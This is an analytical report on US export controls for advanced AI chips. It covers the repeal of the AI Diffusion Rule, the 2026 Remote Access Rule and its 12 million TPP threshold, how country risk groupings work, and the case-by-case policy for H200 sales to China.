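Tom's Hardware gave its figures in Nvidia GB300 chips. An article in National Law Review puts the processor in that system at an estimated 54,000 TPP. At that rate, 1,000 chips come to 54 million TPP, twice what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a middle-group buyer import in a year under the low-volume exception. An order of 100,000 chips comes to 5.4 billion TPP, almost seven times the rule's default three-year allocation for a country. The draft would thus have allowed much larger sales to countries such as Poland or India, provided their governments gave the assurances.

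The draft was stricter than the AI Diffusion Rule for America's closest allies. Bloomberg Government describes it as requiring US approval for exports to anywhere in the world. A German company could have bought any number of chips under the AI Diffusion Rule after signing a certificate, but under the draft it would have needed a license and perhaps an inspection by American officials. Dropping the tiers dealt with Poland's complaint about being in the second tier, partly by withdrawing the first tier's privileges.

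The reports differ on the largest orders. Freifeld wrote that the draft included a possible requirement for investment by foreign countries or security guarantees. Tom's Hardware reported that governments would probably have had to give security assurances and data center operators would also have had to invest. Neither account covers orders between 100,000 and 200,000 chips. Such gaps are to be expected in a document that was still changing. A US official told Reuters that the discussions were preliminary and that the "supposed rule was always a draft and remains a draft".

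The investment condition had a precedent in the Commerce Department's deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both of which had agreed to invest in the United States. On 5 March the department confirmed on X that officials were discussing how to formalize the approach used in those deals. It also ruled out a return to the AI Diffusion Rule, which it called burdensome. The statement gives some support to the leaked document on investment, but not on the sizes of the bands.

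Tom's Hardware argued that the condition could double the cost of a large project if the government required a dollar of American investment for every dollar spent abroad, as it reportedly had in the Gulf. That overstates the burden, because a company that builds a data center in Texas owns something it can earn money from. The condition would still have raised the capital a buyer needed, which favors governments with sovereign wealth funds over most private companies. It also had little to do with diversion, since investing in Texas does not stop chips in Riyadh from being resold. Its purpose was closer to the AI Diffusion Rule's aim of keeping the largest clusters in the United States.

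The administration did not explain the withdrawal. An anonymous former official told Reuters that it probably reflected disagreement inside the administration about how to combine AI supremacy with national security. The way BIS announced the next rule eight months later gave this reading some support.

### The formal repeal

BIS released the Remote Access Rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on publication in the Federal Register three days later. It introduced a license requirement for five countries with a high risk of diversion and a control on data centers that serve restricted companies. It also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS said it had never enforced. Like the Diffusion Rule, it was an interim final rule, so BIS put it into force first and invited comments afterward.

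BIS did not repeal the whole rule. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describe what BIS deleted, and the former also identifies two parts it kept.

| Part of the AI Diffusion Rule | Outcome |
|---|---|
| License requirement for every country | Deleted. Licenses depend again on country groups, with some additions |
| License exception for partner countries | Deleted |
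| Low-volume exception | Deleted |
| Validated end user status for data centers | Deleted |
| Control on model weights (4E091) and the foreign direct product rule for them | Deleted |
| Exception for chips used in development and manufacturing | Kept |
| Worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced AI chips | Kept |

The exceptions BIS deleted existed because the AI Diffusion Rule required a license for every destination. Once that requirement was gone, a buyer in Germany or India no longer needed them. But the validated end user program for data centers predated the January 2025 rule. By removing it entirely, BIS closed a route that could have helped data centers in countries where exporters still need licenses.

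A&O Shearman explains that BIS kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule so that advanced AI chips built into foreign-made products would remain under its jurisdiction. This was probably the most valuable provision it kept, because the new data center control applies to chips subject to the EAR, and Taiwanese factories make most of those chips. If BIS had restored the earlier, narrower version, a Taiwanese-made chip shipped directly to a Japanese data center might have fallen outside the EAR, and BIS would have struggled to object when the owner rented it to a company in Shanghai.

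BIS allows shipments already en route on 19 November to proceed under the previous rules, without a license if none was required, as long as they arrive within 30 days, by 19 December. Orders that had not yet shipped do not qualify, even if the customer paid months earlier.

### Who wrote the Remote Access Rule

In its press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the National Security Council and the Treasury. Neither issues export licenses. The National Security Council advises the president and coordinates the agencies, while the Treasury mainly handles financial sanctions and, with other agencies, reviews foreign investment. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a research organization, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

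WilmerHale took the sentence as evidence that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all. This is an inference from one unusual phrase, but two other facts support it. The former official had described a similar split in March. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it explicit power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. Congress has not passed the bill. BIS would therefore have had good reason to make clear that others had decided to act without that power.

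The rule amends BIS's regulations and lists BIS officials as the contacts for questions. Those officials will have to interpret and enforce text that other departments wrote, and decide license applications case by case. If they read a provision more narrowly than the Treasury or the White House intended, a company that followed their advice could see the policy change again.

### The costs and benefits of withdrawing first

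The strongest argument for acting in May 2025 was that, once the compliance date passed, companies would have spent money complying with a system that the administration had already decided to scrap. They would have had to file certificates, apply for validated status and compete for country allocations. Non-enforcement also ended a dispute with allies immediately, whereas a replacement might have taken months to negotiate.

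For most middle-group countries, the relief was smaller than it seemed. Poland was using less than a tenth of its new limit, and smaller buyers could have relied on the low-volume exception. The main beneficiaries were companies planning very large data centers in places such as Malaysia and the Gulf, where the limits would soon have mattered.

The drawbacks of the withdrawal also arose at those data centers. The lawyers' two titles referred to a housemate who threw out a toaster before buying a new one. In May 2025 they warned that the withdrawal seemed to reopen a loophole, because no remaining control would restrict renting computing power to Chinese companies. They pointed out that in October 2023 BIS had said it was still considering how to respond to such rentals, which implied that its existing rules did not cover them. In November 2026 they wrote that, after the withdrawal, Malaysia,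 Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, and that data centers there sold computing power to China.

The withdrawal did not cause all of this. The lawyers trace the surge in imports to the early 2020s, before the AI Diffusion Rule existed, and even that rule would not have restricted most rentals. Its limit on chips per country might have had more effect, because a Malaysian data center cannot rent out GPUs it could not import. With a default allocation of about 50,000 GPUs, plus whatever validated end users installed, Malaysia could still have hosted a large industry, but BIS would have known who was building it.

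Companies that entered the rental business during those 18 months may already have broken BIS's rules. BIS maintains that its 2023 rule required a license to supply chips to a data center if a restricted company was the exclusive or main remote user, taking more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to disclose it voluntarily. The lawyers in National Law Review object that this makes the ban retroactive, since BIS had given the industry reason to think such rentals were lawful. BIS can reply that the 2023 text never changed, but its 2023 comments and earlier advice on cloud services suggested that no license was needed, and it could have published its interpretation in May 2025 along with the other guidance.

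Instead of setting the whole rule aside, BIS could also have postponed the compliance date while it drafted a replacement, which would have spared companies the same expense and left the text intact for a shorter time. Or it could have suspended only the tiers and allocations, which had angered allies, and kept enforcing the conditions on renting chips for the largest training runs. Kessler's instruction covered the whole rule, although 18 months later the government kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule and wrote a much broader control on rentals.

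## Measuring computing power and setting license thresholds

BIS used TPP for the limits in the AI Diffusion Rule and the Remote Access Rule, while the draft of early 2026 reportedly counted chips. Converted to a common unit, the lowest limit, in the Remote Access Rule, equals about four modern server racks, and the highest, in the draft, is 900 times larger.

### How BIS scores a chip

Training or running an AI model consists mostly of one step repeated trillions of times: multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Engineers call this a multiply-accumulate operation. BIS calculates TPP from how quickly a chip can do it:

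TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

The 2 is there because each step contains a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process.

Nvidia's H100, a data center chip released in 2022, can perform about 989.5 trillion of these operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. On 16-bit numbers it works half as fast, so its TPP is the same. Including bit length lets BIS compare chips whose makers quote speeds at different precisions. The rate comes from the manufacturer's performance claims, as National Law Review (2026) explains, so TPP describes a theoretical maximum. Real workloads run slower because processors spend part of their time waiting for data.

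If the stronger class of 3A090 covered only chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, a buyer could assemble the same computing power from several smaller chips. BIS therefore added a second measure in October 2023, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 is in the stronger class if its density is at least 5.92, which means its logic fits within about 270 square millimeters. The weaker class starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

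A server with eight H100s has an aggregate TPP of 126,656. WilmerHale describes aggregate TPP as covering advanced chips and listed equipment that contains them. By that definition, chips too weak to fall under 3A090 do not count. A cluster of 5,000 chips, each with low density and a TPP just below 2,400, would have nearly 12 million TPP of capacity, but none of it would count toward the limit.

### The limits in chips

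The table converts the main limits into H100s and two newer systems, Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks. A GB200 rack holds 72 B200 chips and a GB300 rack holds 72 B300 chips, which National Law Review estimates at about 36,000 and 54,000 TPP per chip, respectively. For the early 2026 draft, the table treats each GB300 as one B300 processor. It rounds rack numbers up.

| Limit | Aggregate TPP | H100 chips | GB200 racks | GB300 racks |
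|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Rule: access for restricted companies | 12 million | 758 | 5 | 4 |
| AI Diffusion Rule: low-volume exception, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 11 | 7 |
| 2026 draft: faster approval, up to 1,000 GB300s | 54 million | 3,400 | 21 | 14 |
| AI Diffusion Rule: point at which a partner-country buyer's certificate went to BIS | 253 million | 16,000 | 98 | 66 |
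| AI Diffusion Rule: national validated end user, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 245 | 163 |
| AI Diffusion Rule: default country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 305 | 204 |
| AI Diffusion Rule: country allocation with government assurances | 1.58 billion | 99,800 | 610 | 407 |
| AI Diffusion Rule: national validated end user, 2027 | 5.064 billion | 319,900 | 1,954 | 1,303 |
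| 2026 draft: government assurances, up to 100,000 GB300s | 5.4 billion | 341,100 | 2,084 | 1,389 |
| 2026 draft: investment or security guarantees, from 200,000 GB300s | 10.8 billion | 682,200 | 4,167 | 2,778 |

The AI Diffusion Rule's figures are close to round numbers of H100s. Multiplying the White House's GPU equivalents, such as 1,700 for a low-volume buyer, by the H100's TPP of 15,832 gives almost exactly the rule's figures. BIS seems to have started with a number of H100s, the standard chip of 2024, and converted it to TPP so that the limits would also work for later chips. The 12 million in the Remote Access Rule is instead a round number of TPP, and National Law Review points out that BIS did not translate it into hardware.

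Nvidia rates an eight-H100 server at about 10 kilowatts, so the 95 servers needed to cross the 12 million threshold draw roughly 1 megawatt before cooling. That is about a tenth of the 10 megawatts that BIS's May 2025 guidance singled out.

### Limits on chips, purchases and access

A per-chip limit applies from the first unit and is easy to administer, because the seller only has to know the product and the destination. But it treats a chip the same whether it goes into a workstation or a supercomputer. In countries where a listed chip needs no license, it does not stop a buyer from accumulating 100,000 of them.

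Purchase limits only partly address accumulation. Because the low-volume allowance reset every January, a buyer could have ordered 1,699 H100s in December and another 1,699 a few weeks later, and could have accumulated about 5,100 over three years. BIS accepted this because it set the annual allowance well below what the most advanced models require.

The country allocations and company limits in the Bureau of Industry and Security's AI Diffusion Rule instead capped what was installed at any one time, so chips that failed, were lost or moved elsewhere no longer counted. That is sensible for a data center replacing old equipment, but it would also have rewarded an owner who sold chips illegally and reported them as broken, because the report would have freed room for more.

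Purchase limits also do little to control who uses the chips. A Malaysian company could have stayed within its yearly allowance and rented out all the chips it bought. The 12 million limit instead applies to the computing power that a data center provides to restricted companies, regardless of who owns the chips or when they arrived. Once a data center exceeds the limit, a supplier needs a license to send it even one more server. Holland & Knight notes that the limit also applies across linked data centers, which makes it harder to avoid by dividing capacity among several buildings.

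It is less clear whether BIS counts customers' computing power together or separately. WilmerHale describes BIS as adding up the access of all restricted companies at a site, which would put ten Chinese start-ups with 80 H100s each over the limit. The introduction to BIS's rule refers to computing power for "an entity", which could mean that each customer is counted separately. The difference matters most to ordinary cloud providers with many small customers.

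A restricted company could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers without any of them exceeding the limit. The limit also doesn't account for how long the chips are rented. A customer that rents 750 H100s for a year stays under it and uses 6.6 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). Renting 10,000 H100s for a day exceeds it, though this uses only 240,000 chip-hours. A limit on capacity is easier to check than a limit on chip-hours, because a data center operator knows how many chips are assigned to a customer at any moment, but it is a poorer guide to how much training the customer can do over a contract.

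BIS's older control applies when a restricted company uses more than half of a data center's computing power. If a site with 400 H100s rents 250 of them to a Chinese company, the customer has about 4 million TPP, which is a third of the new limit but more than half of the site's computing power. A site with 10,000 H100s could rent out the same 250 chips without meeting either test. Together, the two controls therefore treat small, dedicated sites more strictly than large mixed ones.

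### What 12 million TPP can train

The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.79 million chip-hours on the H800. Nvidia made this chip for China as a version of the H100 with the same TPP but slower connections to other chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s and finished in about 57 days. A cluster of 758 H800s, just over the 12 million TPP line, would need about 153 days to do the same work.

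The calculation assumes that the smaller cluster is equally efficient and never stops for repairs. DeepSeek's figure also leaves out the research and trial runs that came before the final training run, so 153 days is the time needed to train V3 once the method is known.

Adapting a model takes far less computing than training one from scratch. DeepSeek reported that post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, took about 5,000 of the 2.79 million chip-hours. A cluster of 758 chips could do that in about seven hours. A company that starts from an open model, or from stolen weights, can therefore do a good deal while staying below the limit.

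Leading models need much more. In July 2024, Meta reported using about 31 million H100-hours for its largest Llama 3.1 model, which would take 758 chips more than four and a half years. The AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights began at 10^26 training operations. Performing that many would take 758 chips just over two years at the H100's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, and real clusters run well below peak.

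Developers of the most advanced models rarely publish chip-hours, so comparisons with 2026 must rely on cluster size. BIS kept the limits for national validated end users a year behind the frontier, so its 2027 limit of 5.064 billion TPP implies that it expected frontier clusters of about 320,000 H100s in 2026. That is 422 times the Remote Access Rule's limit. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, compares 1.2 million H100-equivalents to what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, which gives a rough guide to a whole company's computing power. That much hardware could supply V3's 2.79 million chip-hours in under two and a half hours.

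BIS wants to limit the running of advanced models as well as their training. If it only wanted to keep restricted companies from training frontier models, it could have set a limit much higher than 12 million TPP. ChinaTalk's estimate of the computing power useful for frontier work counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, or about 32 million TPP for H100s. Running a model for many users also takes a lot of computing power, even if someone else trained it, and ChinaTalk judges the limit low enough to cover large deployments of this kind. The 12 million limit is easier to defend for that purpose, though a customer below the limit can still run a capable model for fewer users.

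### Who crosses a low limit, and what passes a high one

WilmerHale calls the 12 million limit "notably low" and expects more companies to trigger it than would have exceeded the AI Diffusion Rule's low-volume allowance, which was more than twice as large. But the two figures apply to different things. A hospital network in Brazil could own 100 million TPP without triggering the new limit, as long as it provided no computing power to restricted companies. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, it would have needed a license or validated status once it bought more than 26.9 million TPP in a year.

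For buyers with no restricted customers, the main burden is proving that they have none. Suppliers must collect information about a data center's customers before they can conclude that a sale needs no license. A small cloud company with 300 H100s cannot reach 12 million TPP by itself, so its supplier could answer the question by counting chips if the company's sites are not linked to anyone else's. A company with 1,000 has to answer questions about every significant customer. ChinaTalk reports that BIS expects only about a hundred additional license applications a year, so most of the burden would be paperwork that is never submitted to the agency.

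The White House similarly said in January 2025 that the overwhelming majority of chip orders, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organizations, were for fewer than 1,700 GPUs. A limit at that level spares most buyers, but 1,700 H100s could repeat V3's final training in 68 days. An exception meant for harmless orders would therefore also have covered a cluster able to produce one of the better models of 2024. The draft of early 2026 would have gone further, offering faster approval for up to 1,000 GB300s, which on TPP alone could do the same work in about 34 days.

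### What TPP leaves out

TPP measures arithmetic, but AI chips often have to wait for data from memory. National Law Review's table lists the same TPP for the H100 and the later H200 because their processors are equally fast, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80. DeepSeek V3's 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, which fits in a server with eight H200s but not in one with eight H100s. The H200 is better for running large models, yet 758 of either chip cross the 12 million TPP threshold.

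The same gap appeared in the limit on individual chips. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold, and gave it fast memory that made it good at running models. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the US government required a license for the H20 and for any chip matching its memory or connection speed. BIS had to impose this requirement through an instruction to one company because the published thresholds did not cover the chip.

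BIS has taken memory into account elsewhere. In December 2024 it controlled certain high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor in AI chips. In its January 2025 changes for weaker chips, it flagged chips with more than 1,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor. The January 2026 policy on sales to China applies only to chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Covington (2026). AMD's MI325X, with an estimated TPP of 20,919, narrowly qualifies.

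None of the limits on groups of chips includes memory. BIS could add a limit on total memory bandwidth and require a license when a data center exceeds either the computing limit or the bandwidth limit. Manufacturers already publish each chip's bandwidth, so sellers would have little extra work. But a bandwidth limit low enough to matter for H200s might also cover many older servers with little value for advanced AI.

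Networking is harder to account for. A large model runs across many chips at once, and training slows if they exchange data slowly. But BIS's 2022 test of connection speed left the H800 uncontrolled, and DeepSeek trained V3 on it. This suggests that engineers can work around moderately slow connections, which supports BIS's decision to drop the test. Connections between servers matter less for running models, since separate servers can each answer different users. Counting 758 scattered chips the same as 758 tightly connected ones therefore overstates the scattered chips' value for training, but not by much for running models.

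### Fixed and moving thresholds

It takes 758 H100s to exceed 12 million TPP, but only 334 B200s or 223 B300s. The computing power is the same in each case, so better chips do not by themselves make the limit stricter, but they do make it possible to exceed it with an ordinary purchase. What once required 95 servers now requires four racks, and more ordinary data centers will exceed the limit each year. The limit also shrinks relative to the largest clusters. The amount allowed in BIS's schedule for national validated end users tripled between early 2025 and early 2026, a rough indication of how fast BIS expected those clusters to grow.

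Better training methods, by contrast, make a fixed limit less restrictive. Training V3 took about an eleventh of the chip-hours that Meta had reported five months earlier for its largest Llama 3.1 model, and V3 scored higher on most tasks in DeepSeek's published tests. If that trend continues, a restricted company will be able to train better models each year with 12 million TPP, even as that limit shrinks relative to the largest clusters.

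The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has already used several kinds of moving limit. To give industry predictability, it set three years of limits for national validated end users, ending in 2027. Companies could plan around this schedule, but it depended on a forecast. BIS declined to set limits for later years because technology and security needs were changing, and instead planned annual reviews with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense. Reviews can correct a bad forecast, but a developer choosing a site for a data center that will open in three years would not know its limit.

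Limits for universal validated end users were shares of their own total computing power, so they moved automatically. The January 2026 policy also uses a share: an exporter's licensed sales of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the aggregate TPP of the same chip that it has shipped to US customers. Because the chips are identical, this allows at most one chip for China and Macau for every two shipped to US customers. A company that had shipped 100,000 H200s to US customers could seek to export 50,000, or about 792 million TPP, slightly more than the AI Diffusion Rule's three-year allocation for Poland.

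Such a limit needs no forecast and protects American buyers from shortages. But it has little connection to security, because the allowance grows whenever a chip sells well in the United States. The allowance is also based on all sales since the chip's launch, so it never falls.

Under the Export Control Reform Act, rules should be predictable but flexible enough to adapt, and no single design fully satisfies both demands. Which design BIS should prefer depends on the purpose of the limit. The AI Diffusion Rule was meant to keep middle-group countries a generation behind the frontier, so its company limits had to rise as the frontier moved. The Remote Access Rule is meant to stop restricted companies from using American chips for weapons design, cyberattacks and other military work. A model useful for those purposes is still dangerous after better models appear.

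If BIS let the 12 million TPP limit triple every year, in line with its earlier schedule, the limit would reach 108 million TPP by November 2028, enough to repeat V3's final training in 17 days. That would spare many cloud providers a license application but defeat much of the control's purpose. Keeping the limit fixed fits the rule's aim better, and advances in training methods could even justify lowering it. BIS can also restrict exports below the limit, since WilmerHale notes that the rule lets the agency tell particular companies that specified exports need a license. This makes the control more flexible but less predictable, because a data center that has stayed under the published limit may still lose its supply.

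## Sorting countries by risk

Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the destination as well as computing power. With the AI Diffusion Rule's three tiers gone, BIS sorts destinations using the older country groups in the EAR, a separate entry for the United Arab Emirates, and a new list of five countries it considers prone to diversion.

### The current list

Suppliers can export advanced AI chips to most countries without a license from BIS. They can send any number to a company in Germany, Poland or India, for example, unless the buyer is a restricted company or the chips are going to a data center that triggers the remote access control. The table shows the review policies that apply elsewhere, as A&O Shearman and National Law Review (2026) report them.

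| Destination or recipient | License needed? | Review policy |
|---|---|---|
| Most countries | No | None |
| D:1 and D:4 countries that are not also in A:5 or A:6 | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, except for approved recipients | Presumption of approval |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, except for US-headquartered recipients whose suppliers file monthly reports | Case by case |
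| China and Macau, for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, exported from the United States | Yes | Case by case, if the exporter certifies that it meets a set of conditions |
| China and Macau for all other chips, and the rest of D:5 | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Restricted companies in other countries | Yes | Presumption of denial, except case by case for some less powerful chips if the company is headquartered in China or Macau |

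Exports to somewhat fewer than 50 countries now need a license because of the destination. The United Arab Emirates has its own row because its move into Country Group A:5 in July 2026 would otherwise have exempted it.

WilmerHale points out that the license requirement for the five countries applies whatever the buyer plans to do with the chips. If a university in São Paulo wants one server with eight H100s, for example, its supplier needs a license. The AI Diffusion Rule's low-volume exception would have covered the order, but BIS has deleted that exception, and few others are available for the five countries.

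The requirement also covers transfers within each country, so a Malaysian data center that lawfully imported servers in 2025 now needs a license to sell them to another Malaysian company. The requirement probably does not apply to the weaker class of listed chips. BIS put it in a paragraph of the EAR that covered only the stronger class in June, according to *Regional stability* (2026) in eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations. Weaker chips had their own paragraph, which required a license for D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries.

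### Stricter review for Singapore than for Kazakhstan

The review policies oddly treat Kazakhstan more favorably than Singapore. Kazakhstan is in D:1, the group for countries of national security concern, yet applications to export chips there get a presumption of approval. Applications to export the same chips to Singapore, a long-standing American security partner, do not.

Part of the explanation is historical. When BIS first required licenses for D:1 and D:4 in October 2023, it presumed approval. Morrison Foerster describes the November rule as restoring those requirements and adding the five countries. BIS seems to have kept its earlier review policy for D:1 and D:4 and written a new one for the five countries.

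BIS also cited diversion when it added D:1 and D:4 in 2023, so it has applied two review policies to the same concern. The stricter policy is justified if more chips are leaking from Malaysia or Singapore than from Kazakhstan. That is plausible, since far more chips go to Southeast Asia, but smugglers could turn to D:1 and D:4 countries once the five are harder to use.

The practical gap is narrower than the labels suggest. BIS can refuse an application from a D:1 country if something in it looks wrong, and it can approve most applications from the five. The main difference is predictability. A Kazakh company trying to finance a data center can tell its bank that approval is the normal outcome, but a Thai company cannot. Countries that need no license leave a bigger opening for evasion than D:1 and D:4 do. A front company that expects trouble in Malaysia could register in India, where its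 supplier would not have to apply for a license.

For American companies the ranking is reversed. The BIS exemption for US-headquartered recipients applies only to the five-country requirement, so an American cloud provider can equip a site in Malaysia without a license if its supplier files the reports. To equip a site in Kazakhstan, the supplier would need a license, though it could expect to get one.

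### How the five got on the list

The summary of the BIS rule refers to countries with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", but the background section refers to destinations where the risk is "unacceptable". An unacceptable risk would ordinarily call for a presumption of denial, so case-by-case review fits "higher-than-normal" better.

When BIS reviews an application for one of the five countries, it considers the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how effective the country's export controls are, and how well the country coordinates with BIS on enforcement, according to National Law Review. The last two factors depend on the government, not the applicant, so two equally careful companies, one in Singapore and one in Indonesia, could get different answers. This gives companies a reason to press their governments for better enforcement, but it also penalizes them for failings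 they cannot fix.

Those criteria apply to license applications. The published test for adding a country to the list is simply its risk of diversion. The commerce secretary decides in consultation with either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser, but does not need that official's agreement, and BIS need not take public comments first. The secretary can therefore act quickly when smugglers move to a new country. BIS's summary does not mention how a country can be removed from the list.

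Public evidence about the four Southeast Asian countries is mostly about import volume. A National Law Review article places them among the ten largest importers of AI chips but gives no quantities. A high ranking could have several causes, including local demand, American cloud companies building regional data centers, rentals to Chinese customers, and smuggling.

Sales figures can mislead too, particularly for Singapore. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed about 18 percent of its revenue to customers billed in Singapore, but said that shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 percent. Many customers only handled their invoices there. Treating billing figures as imports would overstate the number of chips in Singapore roughly tenfold.

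Stan reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. In February 2025 Singapore prosecutors charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about where equipment would end up. These cases support the view that diversion happens through Singapore, but they do not show how common it is there compared with other trading hubs.

The lawyers also give a reason to doubt that smuggling explains most of the imports. They think some chips probably did go on to China, but ask why anyone would take that risk when renting out the computing power seemed legal. This is a good argument about the period before November 2026. It also helps justify the new list, because BIS has now restricted large rentals, which gives Chinese customers a stronger reason to obtain the chips themselves. Requiring licenses for shipments to the countries that hosted the rental business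 would make that harder.

Brazil is the hardest of the five to explain from public information, since the import rankings the lawyers mention do not include it. BIS may have relied on intelligence or open investigations, which it would have good reason to keep secret. But the secrecy leaves the Brazilian government unable to tell what it would have to change, as Poland was under the AI Diffusion Rule.

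Being on the list also affects a country's chip designers. Factories must presume that certain advanced chips they make for other companies are controlled data center chips unless an exception applies. BIS has removed two of the ways to overcome that presumption for designers in D:1, D:4, D:5 and the five countries, or with parent companies there. These designers generally need to be on BIS's approved list or to qualify as "authorized". A Brazilian start-up designing an advanced chip therefore faces extra checks at a Taiwanese factory because BIS worries that Nvidia's chips are leaking out of Brazil. The risks are related, since a Chinese company could also set up a design firm in a third country, but evidence of chip leaks is weak evidence of that.

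BIS says the Commerce Department will watch for governments that tolerate evasion of the rule. It may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system, and may put the foreign companies and individuals involved on the Entity List. Import restrictions would hit industries unrelated to chips. Much will depend on how the department interprets "tolerate", because it may struggle to tell a government with few inspectors from one that chooses to ignore evasion.

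### The exception for China

China is the biggest exception to the ranking. On 15 January 2026, BIS adopted a case-by-case policy that carried out President Trump's announcement that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent.

To qualify, a chip must be within the policy's limits on TPP and memory bandwidth and must have been on sale in the United States when the policy appeared. The TPP limit of 21,000 falls between two generations of Nvidia chips, so the H200 qualifies but the newer B200 does not. The H200 has less than half the B200's estimated computing power, while AMD's MI325X, which barely qualifies, has about 58 percent.

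The policy covers only exports from the United States. Covington explains that BIS still presumes denial for chips shipped to China from any other country. An H200 made in Taiwan must therefore go to a US laboratory for testing before it can be shipped to Shanghai. On 14 January the president imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of similar chips that do not help build up the American technology supply chain, and the tariff would presumably apply to chips that enter only for testing. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government taxes the chips on import instead.

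The conditions, which the Federal Register (2026) sets out in full, fall into two main groups. Some protect American customers:

- The exporter must show that the sale will not delay any US order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal delivery times, or divert factory capacity from chips for American users.
- Total sales of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the computing power of the same chip sold in the United States.

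Others concern what happens in China:

- The chips must not be for military, intelligence or weapons uses, and no military user may have remote access to them.
- The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and how it screens its customers.
- The exporter must list any cloud customers from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.
- A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on models trained on them to customers that the application did not name, unless BIS agrees.

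An independent laboratory must also confirm the chip's performance. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there, and have no stake in the sale beyond its fee. It can test a sample it picks from each batch, and BIS can disqualify it at any time. The testing guards against a manufacturer selling a faster chip under an approved name, but it doesn't show who will use the chip.

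The January conditions require an exporter to separate military from civilian uses, and BIS relies on what the Chinese buyer tells the exporter. BIS says it will routinely check relevant parts of the certifications, but American law can reach the exporter more easily than the buyer. The requirement is hard to reconcile with BIS's 2022 argument that China's policy of military-civil fusion was one reason the two uses were difficult to separate. BIS can answer that it keeps the power to refuse any application and has limited the exception to chips already behind the best American ones.

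The policy BIS wrote in January treated Chinese companies better at home than abroad. BIS would consider H200s for a cloud company in Beijing case by case, but would still presume denial for the same company's subsidiary in Singapore. A&O Shearman describes the policy after November as also covering companies headquartered in China or Macau, which may mean that BIS has removed the difference. An independent Malaysian company buying H200s also receives case-by-case review, so the review policy for this chip is now formally the same for China and Malaysia, although the conditions for China are much heavier.

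BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more license applications a year. Chinese regulators may have more effect than American ones on how many chips are sold. In January, Covington reported that Beijing had apparently told several companies it would not approve H200 imports outside special cases such as university research. In February, Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small amounts of H200s for Chinese customers, but that the company had not yet earned any revenue from them and did not know whether China would allow the imports.

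Members of Congress have tried to limit such sales by law. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China, much as it can with major arms sales. An earlier proposal, the GAIN AI Act, would have required chipmakers to serve American buyers first. In 2025 the Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill, but the final bill left it out. BIS's condition on American supply serves a similar purpose for H200s, but BIS can drop the condition whenever it chooses, which it could not do with a statute.

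### Alliance, diversion record or equivalent controls

The list mixes several reasons for treating one country better than another. The AI Diffusion Rule's 18 partners came closest to sorting by alliance, and some of that approach remains in groups A:5 and A:6. Countries in those groups do not need a license for advanced AI chips, even if they are also in D:1 or D:4, unless BIS says otherwise, as it has for the Emirates. Sorting by alliance rewards governments that already have close ties with Washington. It is also practical, because allies are more likely to share intelligence and help with investigations, and alliances change slowly enough for companies to plan around them.

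A government gets better treatment by negotiating, as the Emirates did when they promised investments in American data centers, but few countries could offer as much. Poland complained under the AI Diffusion Rule because being a close military ally had not been enough to put it in the top tier. A favorable group may not help for every purpose. Israel avoids the license requirement for D:4 countries because it is in A:6, but Holland & Knight notes that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized" because Israel is in neither A:1 nor A:5. Singapore has also been in A:6, and BIS has now put it on the list of five.

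Singapore's case points to the main weakness of sorting countries by alliance, which is that friendly governments can host companies that smuggle. Sorting by diversion record is more directly connected to what BIS is trying to prevent. It favors countries from which few chips leak, whatever their politics, and BIS gives this principle for the five.

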